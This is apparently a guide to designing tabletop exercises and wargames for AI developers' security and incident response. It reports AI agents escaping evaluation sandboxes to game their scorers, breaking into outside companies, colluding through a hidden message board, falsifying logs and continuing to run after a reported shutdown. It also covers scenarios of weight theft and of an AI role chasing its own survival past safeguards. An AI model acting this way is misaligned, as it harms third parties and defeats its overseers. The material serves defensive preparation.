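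The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war, whereas a rogue agent would call for rapid cooperation with China. They saw little chance of preparing for both at once, so they wanted much faster ways to trace an attack and measures that would make sense whoever was behind it. In all four runs, they doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown of the affected systems. Many also noted that AI expertise is mostly in private companies, so the government might need the developers' help to analyse a rogue agent.

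Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, ran an exercise about US-China competition six times. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. A leading US company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it calls AGI and asks for government support. The players had to judge whether either technical claim was true. Those who thought reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

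The European exercises of 2026 focused more on a developer's relations with its government. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the state had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model for anyone to download, and the government lost the leverage it had held over a single company. The officials debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis and concluded that they needed to agree on thresholds in advance.

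*Responding to the Unknown* (2025), from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, recounts an exercise at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in April 2025. It started with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference and hints that China might have achieved AGI. Participants played roles such as the CIA, the State Department and China. One attendee concluded that no plan existed for any of these contingencies. That is one person's impression, but RAND's players also described the lack of a response plan.

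### How a government might treat the developer

A company that reports an escaped agent should expect officials to ask whose agent it is, whether somebody released it on purpose and whether a foreign state was involved. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted answers to these questions before deciding whether to confront China or cooperate with it. The developer's logs might be the best evidence available, so its staff should know who can release them to the government and how quickly. The players also thought it was worth isolating data centres that might be compromised, whoever had caused the attack, so a developer could lose access to its own computers before it had worked out what went wrong.

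Officials may also doubt what the company tells them. In Two Moonshots they wanted to verify a claim of success, and in the European sessions they worried that the developer's voluntary risk assessments might be biased. In a crisis, evidence that an outside assessor has already checked would therefore be more useful than the chief executive's assurances.

The European players saw that acting against a company the state had backed would mean admitting a failure of governance, which might protect the company for a while. But they also saw public funding and government contracts as leverage for getting information from it.

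This is better evidence of what officials would ask than of what a cabinet would do, because the players talked for two hours and faced no consequences. In Robot Insurgency, analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places.

### Why seating officials does not train company staff

In these exercises, the developer mostly provides information or asks for help. Robot Insurgency begins long after any chance to halt the training run has passed. The Institute for Security and Technology's scenario starts closer to that moment, but the roles named in its account are government agencies and foreign actors. A security lead who plays the secretary of state may understand the US government better afterwards, but doesn't practise overruling a research lead.

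RAND's sessions also have a different purpose, which is to find out which capabilities and plans the US government lacks. The resulting list is valuable to policymakers, but staff can't rehearse a plan that their employer hasn't written. Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026) describes a RAND scenario in which players act as business and civil society leaders, but even those roles are quite different from the work of on-call staff.

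Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games, four of which were for groups from AI companies. In those four, as in the others, a single team played an entire company.

The two-turn format would transfer easily. A developer could have its real on-call engineer, security lead, research lead and lawyer play, and open with the alert at 3:10 a.m. The second turn might begin 40 minutes later, with new logs showing that the agent had reached an outside server. RAND asks players to reassess their first decision, which is worth keeping. Its rule that nobody needs to prepare is less suitable, because staff should bring the procedure they are supposed to follow.

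### Signs of the wrong format

The clearest sign that an exercise has the wrong format is that everyone agrees to halt the run but nobody can say how. More discussion won't help, so the company needs a live drill. In other cases, engineers stop the job in 30 seconds during a drill, then admit that in reality they would have phoned their manager first. They need a tabletop exercise that includes the manager.

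If a session ends with a long list of plans that someone still needs to write, it was an exploration, even if the invitation called it training. An exploration can be useful, but the organiser shouldn't record it as training. A session also shouldn't count as training for the chief executive if a deputy attended instead, unless the deputy would really make the decision.

If players spend the first hour learning the rules, the game is probably too elaborate for the simple decision it is meant to train. A game is also a poor choice for a sponsor who wants a number. According to War on the Rocks, games can't credibly predict how a new weapon will perform or give a detailed account of what it will cost to acquire. They are no better for measuring how fast a developer's stop order works, but the developer can measure that with a drill on a copy of the cluster.

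## Writing a security scenario from the threats a developer faces

After choosing a decision and a format, the organiser needs a story that brings the players to that decision. This means picking an asset, an adversary and the adversary's route to the asset, then settling what the players can see and when. The evidence usually takes longer to write than the plot, because players who read logs for a living will notice if one looks fake.

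### Start from the loss

STPA-Sec, a method for finding the design flaws behind both accidents and attacks, works backwards from losses to attacks. Analysts first list the losses they must prevent, then the hazards that lead to those losses, then the "unsafe control actions" that lead to the hazards. An unsafe control action can be an omission, such as a system failing to send an alert. Finally, the analysts look for attacks that would cause these actions.

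For a developer, the loss might be a stolen model. The hazard would be a copy of the weights on a machine the company doesn't control, and the unsafe control action would be an engineer noticing an unusual transfer and letting it continue. From these, the writer knows, before inventing an attacker, who has to play and which mistake the exercise must allow.

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame at Carnegie Mellon University about a swarm of surveillance drones guarding a base. AI software let one person supervise the whole swarm. The defending team, Blue, used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. The attacking team, Red, used a modified version of the method and had only partial knowledge of the system. Red came up with 21 attacks. Blue had not anticipated 11 of them, and ten succeeded at least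 partly.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that the method enables defenders to anticipate attacks, but that is too favourable given that Blue missed 52 per cent. No other team tried ordinary brainstorming, so we can't tell from the exercise whether STPA-Sec did any better. Both teams listed the same four losses, yet Blue completely overlooked one hazard, a drone that becomes uncontrollable. People who know a system well can miss such a hazard, so a security lead shouldn't write the scenario alone. A colleague with no detailed knowledge of the defences can play Red's part for an afternoon.

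In one of the attacks, nobody could tell on paper whether Blue's defence would work, so the organisers concluded that it needed practical red teaming. If a scenario's plot depends on whether a safeguard holds, someone should test that safeguard first, or the players will spend the session arguing about it.

### Four adversaries

The scenarios in this table are invented, one for each kind of adversary.

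| Adversary | Asset and route | What players see first | The costly choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State intelligence service | Algorithmic know-how, through a researcher it has befriended | The researcher mentions, weeks late, an offer of a well-paid advisory post | Take the researcher off the project just before a release |
| Criminal group | Passwords and access keys, through a software tool the developer buys in | The supplier publishes a warning | Replace every key in the company during a product launch |
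| Human insider | Model weights, through access the job requires | A large copy at an odd hour, with a plausible work reason | Suspend a senior colleague on incomplete evidence |
| The developer's own AI agents | Control of research computers, through access granted for a test | A network alert that staff trace to an evaluation | Stop the evaluation and delay the model |

State adversaries rarely need exotic technology, though scenario writers may be tempted to give it to them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain algorithmic insights. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence gathering and exploiting weaknesses in personnel and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. A state scenario can therefore start with a friendly conversation at a conference.

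The scenario should also leave the attacker's identity uncertain for some time. The Next Web reports that APT27, a group linked to China, used Google's Gemini model to speed up work on a tool for disguising where intrusions come from. As of February, Google had seen state-backed groups use Gemini for reconnaissance but had not seen them breach frontier models, according to Paganini (2026), in *Google*, though such a report would not include a theft that nobody detected. The writer therefore has no confirmed state theft of a frontier model from that report to use as a template, and should write out the scenario's assumptions about the attacker so that someone else can challenge them.

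Criminals have become faster. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected financially motivated attacker whose AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed their own technical problems. If the same attack takes a week in a scenario, staff will practise at an unrealistically slow pace. A developer may also learn of an attack from somebody else. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised several widely used software projects, including LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models. A developer that uses such a tool would hear about the compromise from its supplier or the press and have to act before knowing whether it was affected.

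### The Maryland insider-threat simulation

Human insiders are hard to write because most odd behaviour at work is innocent. Capps and Ellis built an exercise around this difficulty at the University of Maryland for the US Department of Defense, described in *Countering Insider Threat (CInT) Simulation* (2021). It takes four 90-minute sessions. The players act as five senior managers at an invented defence contractor: the heads of security, information systems, human resources and research, and a chief of staff. None of them can give the others orders, and their instructions conflict. For example, the head of security would lose the job after a leak, while the head of research wants the loosest rules possible and resents the meeting.

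In the first session, the players learn that a competitor has lost classified research, apparently to an insider, and they propose protective measures. In the second, the chief executive responds with a draft policy that mixes sensible rules with alarming ones, and the players have to work out which parts to keep. Security staff would monitor employees' personal social media, and an employee could be fired for a single violation, but senior managers would be exempt from both rules.

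In the third session, players read nine short cases and must say what the risk is in each and what the company should do. In one, an assistant has sent a print job of more than 200 pages to the executives' copier. In another, an engineer has begun keeping strange hours, has bought a vintage Corvette and looks at yachts online. In a third, a new scientist, who was born in China and whose parents still live there, has used an unauthorised flash drive on a classified computer.

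In the last session the instructors can reveal what happened. The assistant was printing fliers for a granddaughter's school election. The engineer had inherited the car from his grandmother. The scientist wasn't disloyal but had never opened the security manual, and the flash drive, bought at a small shop outside a Navy base, could still have carried something harmful. In another case, protesters always know when the company's research ship will sail, and three employees look suspicious. The ship's captain is the unwitting source. Her daughter hears the schedule in family conversation and passes it to a friend among the protesters. Two cases about research partners stay unresolved because the players don't have enough information.

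A developer could keep this structure and replace the classified documents with model weights, but it should require players to reach a decision. The Maryland players may submit conflicting recommendations if they can't agree, and nobody has to act on them. In a developer's version, players could have to decide before the weekend whether to suspend a researcher's access, with a rival waiting to hire that researcher if the suspicion proves wrong. The simulation is a good template, but Capps and Ellis report no results from playing it, so they don't show that it makes players better at recognising insiders.

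### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent can become an insider threat without a grievance or a bribe. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Around 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated with one another, and about 700 joined the attack. A scenario about agents plotting to seize the company would miss the more ordinary danger of many agents trying too hard to pass a test.

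In its technical report, OpenAI gives enough dates to reconstruct who noticed what:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and saw that agents were using a shared server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
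- On 5 July, after that server had failed, responders found that agents had taken it over. They removed the agents' access and rebuilt it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.
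- On 19 July, another alert arrived at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and informed the company. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

Staff had seen the message board twice before 5 July, but the leaders who handled the incident that day did not know it existed or understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating. A tabletop exercise can reproduce this failure well. The facilitator gives the May observation to someone from research and the June alert to the on-call engineer, without telling either what the other has received. The exercise then shows whether they share the information, which a briefing about the incident would not.

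The writer needs a private timeline with columns for what happened, what trace it left, and who receives that trace and when. The trace column should be empty in some rows, because some events leave no trace that anyone could find in time. The writer also has to keep later events out of the introduction. On 27 June nobody had yet attacked Hugging Face, and a player who reads about the attack in the introduction will naturally stop the run.

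METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. A scenario can therefore include an agent's own log that falsely indicates all is well, provided that players can get a more reliable source, such as a network record, if they ask for it.

All of this depends heavily on OpenAI's own account. METR's team spent six days on site and studied how the agents behaved, but their remit didn't cover OpenAI's investigation or planned fixes. No independent source explains why on-call staff let the June run continue. The scenario writer therefore has to invent the reasons, and should label them as invented so that participants don't take a guess about their colleagues' motives as fact.

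The decision to restart deserves its own scenario. OpenAI says it will clarify who may pause an activity, isolate systems and approve bringing them back. On the morning of 7 July, players could have a rebuilt server, a list of completed fixes and a message from a research colleague who remembers something odd from May. The writer can later add a discovery from the real incident. On 29 July, six days after staff had reported the model family shut down, they found another version still running.

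Hugging Face's experience suggests an inject that hampers the response itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. It then switched to a freely downloadable model run on its own computers. An AI developer might face a worse problem, since the model best able to read the logs could belong to the same family as the model under suspicion.

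### When a contractor runs the test

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular, a security-testing firm. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

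Anthropic began the review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By Friday it had identified the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday and published its account the following Thursday. Anthropic reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

That weekend would make a good tabletop exercise. On Friday evening the players know that their model has broken into three companies, but not yet how much it took. The lawyer wants to read the contract with the testing firm, while the security lead wants to warn the victims at once. Someone also has to call a company that hasn't noticed the breach and explain that an AI model got into its systems months ago.

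A fault at the contractor may also affect its other customers. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August. Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) quotes, at second hand, a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. CyberScoop reports that Irregular said it had provided the internet access unintentionally. Players who discover such a fault on a Friday have to decide whether to warn their competitors before they have finished their own investigation. When Anthropic published its findings, it urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

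The writer can also make the first explanation wrong, or at least incomplete. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. It later changed its assessment, concluding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. In an exercise, a correction like this should arrive after the players have told the press that the problem was a configuration error. They then have to decide whether fixing the configuration is enough and whether the same person should still lead the response.

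Scenario writers can easily draw outside pressure from public accounts of real incidents. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* that Meta's admission came one day after it launched its first coding agent. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president faced journalists' questions two days after the company's disclosure, while the investigation was still going on. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive requested $100 million worth of computing. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to The Record's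 *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

These injects suit an exercise about fallout. In an exercise about stopping a run, the pressure should come from inside the company, such as a missed deadline or a research lead who has seen ten false alarms this month.

### Setting the clock

In a scenario about the theft of model weights, the pace depends on the size of the file and the speed of the transfer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it out takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. The model size is only an example, and a thief who can compress the file needs proportionally less time.

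The fast transfer trains minute-by-minute response. Suppose a company needs 61 minutes to act on an alarm, the worst case under OpenAI's published procedure for stopping a run. In that time about 460 gigabytes would leave, or 23 per cent of the model. In the slow version, only about 0.2 per cent leaves in an hour, so nobody needs to hurry. That version tests whether anyone notices a small, steady flow of data among the legitimate traffic. It also tests the company's routines, because at 27 megabits per second the whole file leaves in just under a week, and a thief could fit the theft between two weekly reviews.

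The timeline below is also illustrative. The percentages show how much of the model has gone at each point.

| Step | Fast version, 1 gigabit per second | Slow version, 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| The transfer starts and players see nothing | 1:00 a.m. (0%) | Day 0 (0%) |
| First sign | 1:40 a.m.: an automatic alert reaches the on-call engineer (15%) | Day 3: an analyst notices slightly higher outgoing traffic (16%) |
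| Innocent explanation | 2:20 a.m.: a researcher says a backup was due tonight (30%) | Day 7: a team says it is trying out a new storage service (38%) |
| Conflicting evidence | 2:40 a.m.: the destination isn't on the approved list, but the list is out of date (38%) | Day 10: the storage service has no record of the trial (54%) |
| Forced choice | 3:00 a.m.: cut the connection and interrupt service to customers, or wait for the backup team to answer (45%) | Day 11: suspend a senior researcher's account days before a launch, or keep watching (59%) |
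| The transfer ends | 5:27 a.m. (100%) | Midday on day 18 (100%) |

The fast version can run in real time, since only 80 minutes pass between the first alert and the choice. In the slow version the facilitator has to skip days, so it is a poor test of how quickly people react but a reasonable test of whether they follow up on small oddities.

The choice at 3:00 a.m. works because the players can calculate the harm from delay. The developer loses another 7.5 per cent of the model every 20 minutes. Cutting the connection also does harm, and the writer should quantify it, for example as the number of customers who lose service. The clock should keep running while the players talk, so that waiting counts as a decision. If the facilitator stops it, they will talk until they are certain, which the engineer on call can't do.

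Somebody will ask whether 45 per cent of a model would be useful to a thief. The writer should ask a specialist beforehand, because the whole decision may depend on the answer.

### Faults to look for in a draft

Rehearsing the July break-in, now the obvious scenario for any developer, is risky because it teaches staff to look for a broken barrier. In the Claude incidents at Irregular, the connection was open and there was no barrier to break. In a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, as Anthropic notes, and the model still took unauthorised actions. A developer can keep the same decision in each exercise and change the adversary or the route, so that players practise judging evidence instead of just recognising a plot.

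Another draft may have only one acceptable answer, usually to shut everything down. That is fine if the exercise tests a written rule, as the night-halt exercise does, but it leaves executives guessing what the facilitator wants. One remedy is to write three explanations for the same opening injects, such as a thief, a real backup and an agent copying files for its own task, and draw one by lot on the day. If the draw takes place after the players have interpreted the opening injects, the facilitator can't steer their interpretation, even by accident. The facilitator should still tell players which explanation was drawn.

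Writers also misjudge the adversary's strength. A thief who sets off every alarm makes the security team look better than it is, while an attacker who can get past anything convinces players that their choices don't matter, so they stop trying. RAND's security levels help because each comes with a rough budget and number of staff, which the writer can give the adversary and then enforce. A criminal group with $1 million shouldn't gain a spy in the building because the players did well in the first hour. The company's real defences should work as well in the scenario as they do in its tests.

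The last fault is that a realistic scenario can give an attacker valuable information. It may list an untested safeguard, how long staff take to respond and the name of the one person who can order a halt. The writer can describe the route in general terms and invent names for systems, since players rarely need the technical details to make the decision. Any details the facilitator needs can go in a separate annex that very few people see. Red's team at Carnegie Mellon worked out the essential functions of Blue's system without inside knowledge, which suggests that a plausible plot doesn't need the company's most sensitive records.

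Unlike most companies, an AI developer also has to consider that its own agents might read a scenario. OpenAI found that some of its agents, after reaching the internet, read the published paper and code behind their evaluation to learn how it would be scored. Agents with access to a company's files might just as readily find a scenario about catching agents. The developer should therefore keep the scenario off any system its agents can search and out of the data it uses to train the next model.

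## Casting the teams, setting their goals and resolving their moves

A scenario sets out how a crisis begins, but the opposing teams' decisions determine how it continues. The organiser can still shape the game by choosing who plays on each team, what the team's goals are and how the facilitator decides the outcome of each move. Staff can draw false lessons from any of these choices. They may trust a defence that held only because the designer gave it a generous dice bonus, or fear a rival company that seemed reckless only because of the person playing it.

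The designers of two games about the race to build advanced AI have described their methods in some detail. They made the games to explore possible futures and educate players, so a developer would have to adapt them to train its own staff.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, two teams usually play governments and two play multinational technology companies. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version for eight players. China and the United States each had a president and a defence chief, while Tencent and Alphabet each had a chief executive and a head of the AI lab. Sessions now have four to twelve players and last about four hours, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Avin conceived the game. Each round represents two years, and a game often covers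 ten to fourteen years. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, Gruetzemacher said that attempts to shorten the game hadn't worked, although players can finish an abbreviated version in about three hours.

A round goes roughly like this:

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses two "policy actions". These can be almost anything its characters could plausibly do, such as lobbying a government, poaching a rival's researchers or stealing its technology.
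3. Each team divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which earlier ones.
4. All the teams commit to their moves before they know what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves the moves together.
5. The facilitator privately tells teams how their secret moves went and announces public developments to everyone.

Because some moves are secret, a company team may plan its next release without knowing that a state team already has its model. The limit of two policy actions also forces each team to set priorities. A company that uses one on lobbying and the other on hiring has none left to look for a spy. The limit reflects a chief executive's attention reasonably well but a whole company's capacity poorly, because the security team would keep working while the chief executive lobbied.

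Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power, which roughly stand for influence, military force and hacking ability. The scores help determine whether a move succeeds, and moves can change the scores. Research also depends on luck. In the 2020 version, each team had limited research "talent" and rolled one die for every unit it put into a project. Another score, "world chaos", measured global instability, including the harm from AI.

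CSER notes that the designers later gave the teams victory conditions. A game can also end in a collective loss, in which no team wins, however far ahead it was. Without the collective loss, a company would have little reason to slow down for anyone else's sake. The teams still need separate goals, because players who could only win or lose together might agree to be careful in the first round and have nothing left to argue about.

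A developer could use the same structure inside one company. The research team might win if the model ships by Friday, and the security team might win if it has explained every unusual transfer by then. Both would lose if the weights leaked. Each team would have its own two actions per round, so the others could still act when the chief executive was busy.

### What three facilitators took from 43 games

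Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied games played between September 2020 and July 2024. An expert in eliciting judgements led a structured discussion with the three senior facilitators. They discussed which insights decision-makers most needed to hear, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the games had changed the facilitators' own views.

The facilitators had record forms for only 17 of the games. For the other 26 they relied more on memory, in some cases of sessions from nearly four years earlier. People remember a game that ended in a nuclear exchange better than one that ended quietly after a trade agreement. The study is therefore a good source on what can happen in such games, but weak evidence of how often each outcome occurs.

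Frequent thefts of weights and algorithmic secrets made cybersecurity critical to the outcome. States that fell behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. Teams often reached international agreements but found them hard to sustain. Gruetzemacher told Axios that one of the biggest variables was who held power in the United States.

The technology firms in these games usually ended up in a race, and they stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. This may reflect players' stereotype of a cynical technology firm rather than how real companies would behave. Only four of the 43 games were for AI companies, and Avin and colleagues had noticed earlier that many players knew roughly what a US president cares about but not what a technology chief executive or the head of an AI lab cares about. Four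 games are too few to tell whether people from AI companies play the part differently.

A developer can easily check this for its own staff. In each round, a note-taker lists what the company team tells the government about safety and, separately, how much research capacity it gives to safety. At the end of the game, the facilitator compares the two lists, and the players can explain any differences without having to remember what they promised.

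Some patterns in play may come from the rules. In the 2020 games, Avin and colleagues found that players nearly always kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the resources they could spare, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. Real companies may well do the same, but in the game every team must allocate research in every round, so teams continue by default and have to deliberately break the routine to stop. An organiser who wants to study whether players would halt should give them a round in which continuing also requires a decision.

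### How a dice rule becomes a lesson

Suppose a state team tries to steal a company's model. Each side rolls a six-sided die and adds a bonus for its cyber power, which is 3 for the attacker and 2 for the defender. The theft succeeds only if the attacker's total is higher. This example is illustrative and does not show the rules of Intelligence Rising.

The two dice can fall in 36 equally likely ways. The attacker needs to roll at least as high as the defender, which happens in 21 of the 36 cases, or 58 per cent. Suppose that two companies share warnings and staff, which raises the defender's bonus to 4. The attacker then has to roll at least 2 higher than the defender, which happens in only 10 cases, or 28 per cent.

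Players will probably leave convinced that companies should cooperate on security. They may be right, but the game isn't evidence for it, because the result came from the designer's choice of a bonus of 4. Another designer might think that cooperation also gives the attacker a second way in, since a breach at either company would now expose the model. That designer would let the attacker try both companies in each round.

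| Illustrative rule | Chance of theft in one round | Chance of at least one theft in five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One company alone, die + 2 | 58% | 99% |
| Pooled defence, die + 4 | 28% | 80% |
| Pooled defence, die + 4, attacker tries both companies | 48% | 96% |
| Pooled defence, die + 3, attacker tries both companies | 66% | Over 99% |

Under the last rule, pooling makes theft more likely than for one company alone, so the same players would draw the opposite lesson. The number of attempts also matters. If the attacker tries again in every round of a five-round game, even the good pooled defence fails in four games out of five, and players might conclude that no defence works. The rule for ties has a large effect too: if the attacker won them, it would succeed in 26 and 15 cases out of 36 under the first two rules, instead of 21 and 10.

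Luck can also hide the lesson the designer intended. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that teams that pool their cyber defences can still lose to a bad dice roll. An executive who sees this once may remember that cooperation failed and forget that it had improved the odds. The facilitator should tell players the odds afterwards and explain where they came from.

A developer has better evidence for setting the odds than most game designers do. If its red team got past a particular defence in 3 of 12 attempts, that suggests odds of about 9 in 36, close to the die + 4 rule. Twelve attempts are too few to give a precise figure, and a state might be far more capable than the red team. But the players would at least be arguing about their own defences, and more tests could settle the argument.

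### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project is the non-profit that produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people.

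The version on that page starts in April 2027, when a US company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen the weights and is running its own copy. The organisers start there because they consider it the last point in their scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. They also doubt that any AI company's security will soon be good enough to stop China. Because the theft happens before play begins, a security lead can practise responding to it but not preventing it.

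Later sessions have moved the scenario's start date. According to the notice for a session in Montréal, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the scenario starts in January 2028, when a leading company has an AI that works like a remote employee. Players take the roles of the US government, China, the press and public, the AIs themselves, and a leading AI company, with separate roles for its leadership and its safety team. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when the result of a contested action is uncertain. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and represents one to three months.

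Splitting the company in two lets the leadership overrule the safety team. The most distinctive role is the AI, which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played in a session with about a dozen people. He began by rolling dice to set the AI's values, because the organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

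Adler recognized that a human player is limited in this role, which soon calls for a superintelligence. A real system could think of plans that no player would. The other players may also adjust their behavior because they know the person playing the AI as a reasonable colleague. But a human has one large advantage over a scripted AI, because a human actually tries to get past the safeguards and will exploit whatever the others overlook.

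Starting assumptions can strongly affect the outcome, as one player's account of two variants shows. In the first, the US government was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the organisers expect it to be in reality, and it led an international agreement to pause development. The humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent country while everyone else behaved as expected, and the AIs won easily. The player attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States can offer China a share in a future that America would otherwise dominate, the player argued, while China has nothing comparable to offer a leading country that doesn't want to stop. China couldn't even win over partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States.

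These were only two games, and they differed in more than the assumption. One of the organisers thought that China could have played more boldly in the second, so a different person playing China might have changed the result. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. Still, a company that played only one of these variants could easily have formed a firm but mistaken view about whether a pause can work. A developer should play its own scenario at least twice, change one assumption between games, such as whether the rival also stops, and tell the players what changed.

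In the second game, the companies' safety tests unexpectedly failed to catch an AI that wanted power but accepted some ethical limits. The tests mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided anyway. During a power struggle inside one company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. Engineers usually hold those powers, so an organiser who casts only executives would miss this part of the struggle.

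A developer should write its own goals for the AI role, including passing a test by any means, given the July 2026 break-in. The facilitator could roll a die in secret to choose the goal. On 1 to 3, the AI tries to pass its test by any means; on 4 or 5, it follows its instructions but misreads one; and on 6, it tries to avoid a shutdown. These odds, too, are only illustrative. The other players then have to work out the AI's goal from its actions.

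### Playing your own job or someone else's

In an exercise about a written procedure, people should play themselves. The on-call engineer has to find out whether they would really stop the run, and the research lead has to hear the engineer say so. The drawback is that some people will act as the responsible employee they would like to be because colleagues are watching, especially if a manager is present. A decision game in which everyone writes down an answer before anyone speaks reduces this problem.

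Playing somebody else is better for learning what that person will do. Avin and colleagues review work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to forecast decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both did badly when told to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Groups whose members took on the roles and interacted predicted the real decisions much more accurately. The task was much narrower than predicting the future of AI, but a security lead faces a similar one when trying to predict how the research lead will react to an order to halt.

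Roles also change how people read evidence. The same review cites experiments in which people given identical material interpreted it differently, or made different forecasts from it, depending on their assigned role. A developer can test for this by having the security lead and the research lead each write down, before the game, how likely they think it is that a certain alert is a real attack. They then swap jobs for the first hour and answer again in their new roles. If each person's answer moves towards the other's first answer, part of their disagreement comes from their positions rather than from what they know. Afterwards the real research lead should correct how the security lead played the role, since the security lead may otherwise have practised only a caricature of it.

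Having someone play a rival company trains participants to expect a response to their decisions. A chief executive who delays a release in the game might see the colleague playing the rival launch the next morning. A former employee of the rival is a natural choice for the part but may still have a duty of confidentiality, so the role sheet should be based on public documents. The rival's moves are only the colleague's guesses, and the facilitator should write down the reasons for them, because by the following week people may remember them as what the rival would do.

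People who know a subject well can still play their roles badly. In 2025 Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement and assigned roles according to what people knew. It warned that the game was only as good as the players' ability to see things as their characters would. One participant felt that those playing the animal organisations had been badly underprepared and had no strategy to test. Earlier runs and this one all ended in growing conflict between the United States and China. That may be a real danger, but the runs shared the same basic design, so they aren't independent evidence of it.

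Even brief preparation helps. In the early, unstructured games, Avin and colleagues sometimes met each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to develop the role. They asked players to be realistic but not too cautious. About one action in ten should be one that the player thinks the character has only a 10 per cent chance of taking. This rule is useful for an attacking team, which otherwise tends to do what the defenders already expect.

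Employees can learn a lot from playing their own chief executive, including how little information reaches the top, but this does not replace training the chief executive.

### The facilitator's influence

Stephen Downes-Martin, a specialist in wargame validity, argues that the person who adjudicates a wargame is its dominant player, because everyone else has to act within the reality that person creates. Players usually think of the facilitator as a referee instead. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) applies the argument to AI and draws on two centuries of practice. Umpires of the Prussian wargames of the 1820s resolved moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow, and this introduced bias.

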